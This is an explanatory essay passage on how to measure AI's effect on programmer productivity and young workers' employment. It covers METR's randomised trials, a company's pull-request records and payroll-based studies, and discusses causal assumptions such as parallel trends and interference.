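Some evidence supports METR's view. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI saved 6% of the time across the whole trial, 12% on tasks that programmers had expected it to shorten substantially, and 25% for the programmer who gained most. If a third of tasks were missing from the trial and AI would have saved 25% on those, the overall saving would be ⅔ × 6% + ⅓ × 25% = 12%, twice the trial's figure. But nobody timed the missing tasks, so the 25% is a guess.

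### One set of data, several headlines

Even the early-2025 trial, which had fewer of these problems, can give different answers depending on how the effect is measured. The usual summary is the average proportional change in time, which counts a 20-minute task as much as a ten-hour one. An employer who pays by the hour may care more about the change in total hours.

The average proportional change in task time and the change in total time can have opposite signs. Suppose a programmer has two tasks that take one hour each by hand and one that takes ten. With AI, the short tasks take an hour and a half each and the long one takes seven hours. The average proportional change is a 16% increase (the cube root of 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.7 is 1.16), but the total time falls by 17%, from 12 hours to 10.

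METR published its data, and Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalysed the 246 tasks from early 2025.

| Change with AI | Adjusted for programmers' forecasts | Not adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Typical task | 19% longer | 23% longer |
| Total hours | 24% more | 34% more |

The columns differ because of an unlucky draw. Programmers had forecast how long each task would take before the draw, and the tasks on which they could use AI had longer forecasts, averaging 116 minutes against 106 for the others. Adjusting for the forecasts corrects for this. The rows differ because one measures the saving on the typical task and the other the saving in total hours. The main reason these differ seems to be that times varied more with AI, and a few very long tasks add a lot to the total. For returning programmers in the late-2025 trial, the saving was 18% on the typical task and 25% in total hours.

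These averages also don't show how often AI helped. Suppose a trial finds that tasks take 1, 2, 3 or 4 hours by hand, in equal numbers, and 2, 3, 4 or 5 hours with AI. AI might have added an hour to every task. Or it might have helped on half of them, cutting the four-hour tasks to three hours and the three-hour tasks to two, while lengthening the two-hour tasks to four and the one-hour tasks to five. The data can't distinguish these cases because no one can do the same task for the first time both with and without AI. Lijo calculates that in METR's early trial AI could have helped on anything from 3% to 82% of tasks.

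The early result is also less certain than its fame suggests. Because the study had only 16 programmers, its margin of error depends on the method used to calculate it. METR's interval starts at a 2% slowdown, while an alternative that Lijo considers better suited to small groups runs from a very slight speedup to a 42% slowdown. Both intervals include a slowdown of around a fifth as well as a negligible one.

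### Tools that change faster than trials

By the end of 2025, more programmers were using agents, so "allowed to use AI" no longer meant what it had early in the year. As with the Medly tutoring software, the treatment changed faster than researchers could evaluate it.

A newer design doesn't ask anyone to give up AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight working hours for the same task, speeding up a program that gives an AI model extra training. A random draw decided whether they used Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast (8/4.4).

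Participants can't withhold tasks if the researcher sets the task, and programmers who would refuse to work without AI can still join because both groups use it. But this design has a narrower estimand. The 1.8 is the benefit of Fable 5 over Opus 4.6 on one task, and that task has a clear measure of success, which much ordinary work lacks. Estimating the benefit of Fable 5 over no AI would also require the benefit of Opus 4.6 over no AI, which the pilot did not measure.

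Other risks apply to almost any trial of AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines and warns that people in the control group may use AI anyway, that people may share what they learn with colleagues in the other group, and that companies may update a model during a study. If the control group secretly uses AI, the measured benefit would be too small. The recommended precautions include monitoring what people use, fixing the version of the model, and randomising whole teams if colleagues influence each other. Fixing the version makes the treatment well defined, but it also means the result will describe an old model.

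The guidelines also set a p-value of 0.005 as the standard for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. METR's early-2025 slowdown has a p-value of about 0.03, so it would not meet that standard.

A whole company's progress has no control group. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how researchers analyse the tests, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Treating the acceleration as an effect of AI means assuming that METR correctly judged how much other changes contributed. METR's *Independent Assessment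 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this.

### A company that set out to double its output

Company records have an advantage over METR's trials because they include the tasks that programmers would have kept out of an experiment, but they lack random assignment.

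In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its programmers to use AI to double their output within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is based on records of 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active programmer slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

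That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each programmer's output after they started using AI with the change in their coworkers' output over the same months. This is a difference-in-differences design with many starting dates, so it depends on parallel trends.

| Comparison | Increase in pull requests |
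|---|---|
| April 2026 against early 2025, with no comparison group | 109% |
| Preferred estimate, at April 2026 levels of AI use | 46% |
| Average effect of using AI, comparing programmers in the same month | 22% |
| Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted | 14% and 18% |

The last two figures are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The 46% is larger than the 22% because it also includes a gain that grows with programmers' experience with AI, measured by how many lines of code AI has written for them. But programmers who produce more code for any reason also accumulate more AI-written lines, so some of that gain may come from high output increasing measured experience. He and colleagues are more confident in the direction of the gain than in its size.

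Programmers chose when to start using AI, so the obvious threat to the parallel trends assumption is that they started when they became more motivated. Someone who decides in September to impress the boss may start using AI and work harder in the same month, and the method would attribute the gains from both to AI. Output was broadly flat before programmers adopted AI, which supports the assumption for earlier months but can't rule out a change in motivation that began at the same moment. He and colleagues checked some consequences of this. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain, and programmers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

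Automated review could make the estimate too low. After the announcement, AI tools reviewed 82% of pull requests, including those by programmers who weren't using AI themselves. If this made everyone faster, the comparison misses that benefit because it reached both groups. The comparison group was also small by the spring of 2026, with only 36 programmers working without AI after the release of Opus 4.6. People who avoid AI at a company that urges everyone to use it may be unusual in other ways.

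The study's findings are compatible with those of METR's early trial. METR measured minutes per task for experienced open-source programmers using the tools of early 2025, while the study counted pull requests at a company that had unlimited access to AI and was using much better tools by the end. The researchers regard their company as a favourable case, so its gain is better read as an upper limit than as typical of the industry.

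A count of pull requests also leaves out the extra work for colleagues. Each reviewer's load roughly doubled, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Chen and Stratton (2026) found a similar bottleneck in records from 718 companies in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*: AI raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to finished software or to employment. A faster programmer can slow down the colleague who checks the work, so the effect on a company is not the sum of the effects on its programmers.

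Some researchers use an economic model to estimate productivity from the amount of code produced. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents more than double an individual researcher's productivity. The gap between the two figures comes from those assumptions, which counting code cannot test.

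Results in the wider literature also vary. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's programmers, cites observational studies that found early gains that fade within months, no effect, or 40% more pull requests. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in the research, and a typical study uses five of them. They also found that results based on people's opinions were more favourable to AI than results based on objective measurement, as we would expect from METR's early trial.

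### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

If programmers get faster, a company may need fewer of them, or it may sell more software at a lower price and hire more. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) describes both possibilities and concludes that studies can't yet determine the total effect on jobs, because firms' use of AI is still modest and too little time has passed.

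The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect, and followed employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs.

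Calling this an effect of AI requires assuming that employment in the two sets of occupations would otherwise have moved in parallel, which it had not done earlier. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, and it has since fallen by 30. Part of that fall reversed the earlier rise. But relative employment had returned to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022 and kept falling, so about 17 points remain to be explained.

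Older workers serve as a kind of negative control. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%, so a shock that hit everyone in those occupations, such as higher interest rates, can't easily explain the fall among the young. The comparison does less to rule out a general slowdown in hiring, which would hurt new graduates more than 45-year-olds who already have jobs. Exposed occupations recruit more graduates, so a slowdown could be mistaken for an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree.

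They estimate that employment of young people in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 18% relative to the least exposed fifth, but by only 9% after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. If the pandemic damaged graduates' education and made them less attractive to employers, education is a confounder and the smaller estimate is more accurate. If AI replaces young workers by doing what universities teach, education is part of how AI has its effect, and adjusting for it removes some of that effect. The data also fall short of positivity, since no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so a researcher can't compare highly exposed graduate occupations with hardly exposed ones.

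The payroll records may not represent the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in young workers' employment between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI was 13.2% in the payroll data but 2.2% in a large government survey, with an interval from a 5.5% fall to a 1.1% rise. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of their work, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call these patterns descriptive and say that they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused.

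A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, gives some support, reporting similar falls in the hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that hiring rates have fallen since 2022 in every age group, in occupations with both low and high exposure. This suggests that something besides AI has made it harder for young people to find work, though it doesn't rule out an additional effect of AI in exposed occupations.

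### From a relative gap to a total

Even if AI caused the whole 19% gap, it would not have destroyed 19% of young people's jobs. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll data fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses. AI may have contributed to that growth, for example if graduates who would have become programmers took jobs as care workers. Comparing the two sets of occupations can therefore show AI's effect on the gap between them, but not how many young people either would have employed without AI.

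For every 100 people aged 22 to 25 on these employers' payrolls in November 2022, 57 worked in exposed jobs and 43 in others. By June 2026, the 57 had fallen to about 51 and the 43 had risen to about 47. The table gives four explanations of these figures, and in all of them employment in the two sets of occupations would have changed by the same percentage without AI, so the parallel-trends assumption holds.

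| What AI did | Change in both sets of occupations without AI | Effect on exposed jobs | Effect on other jobs | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept young people out of exposed jobs, and none found other work | +10% | −12 | 0 | −12 |
| Kept them out, and half found less exposed jobs | +1.6% | −7.2 | +3.6 | −3.6 |
| Kept them out, and all found less exposed jobs | −2% | −5.1 | +5.1 | 0 |
| Left exposed jobs alone and created others | −11% | 0 | +9 | +9 |

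The last row is far-fetched but consistent with the payroll data. The other three rows differ only in what happened to the people whom employers in exposed occupations didn't hire. Researchers usually assume that AI had no effect on the less exposed jobs, which gives the first row. This no-interference assumption is hard to believe when the same young people can apply for both kinds of job.

To choose between the rows, researchers would need to follow people instead of jobs, because payroll records don't include graduates who aren't hired. Tax records linked to university records could show whether graduates who would once have become programmers are now in other work, still studying or unemployed. Researchers would still have to estimate what these graduates would have done without AI, and comparing them with earlier graduates assumes that the rest of the economy hasn't changed.

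Comparing whole regions would also help. If displaced graduates mostly look for work nearby, total youth employment in a city with many jobs exposed to AI should reflect both the jobs lost and the moves into other occupations. Economists could then compare it with total youth employment in a city with few exposed jobs. The comparison would miss nationwide effects of AI, such as lower software prices. To include those, economists need a model of how customers and employers respond to lower costs.

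Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, but note that this has its own difficulties. Firms that adopt AI may have been growing already. They may also win customers from firms that don't, and hire people those firms would otherwise have hired. A study could then find that AI creates jobs at the firms that use it, even if the total number of jobs hasn't changed.
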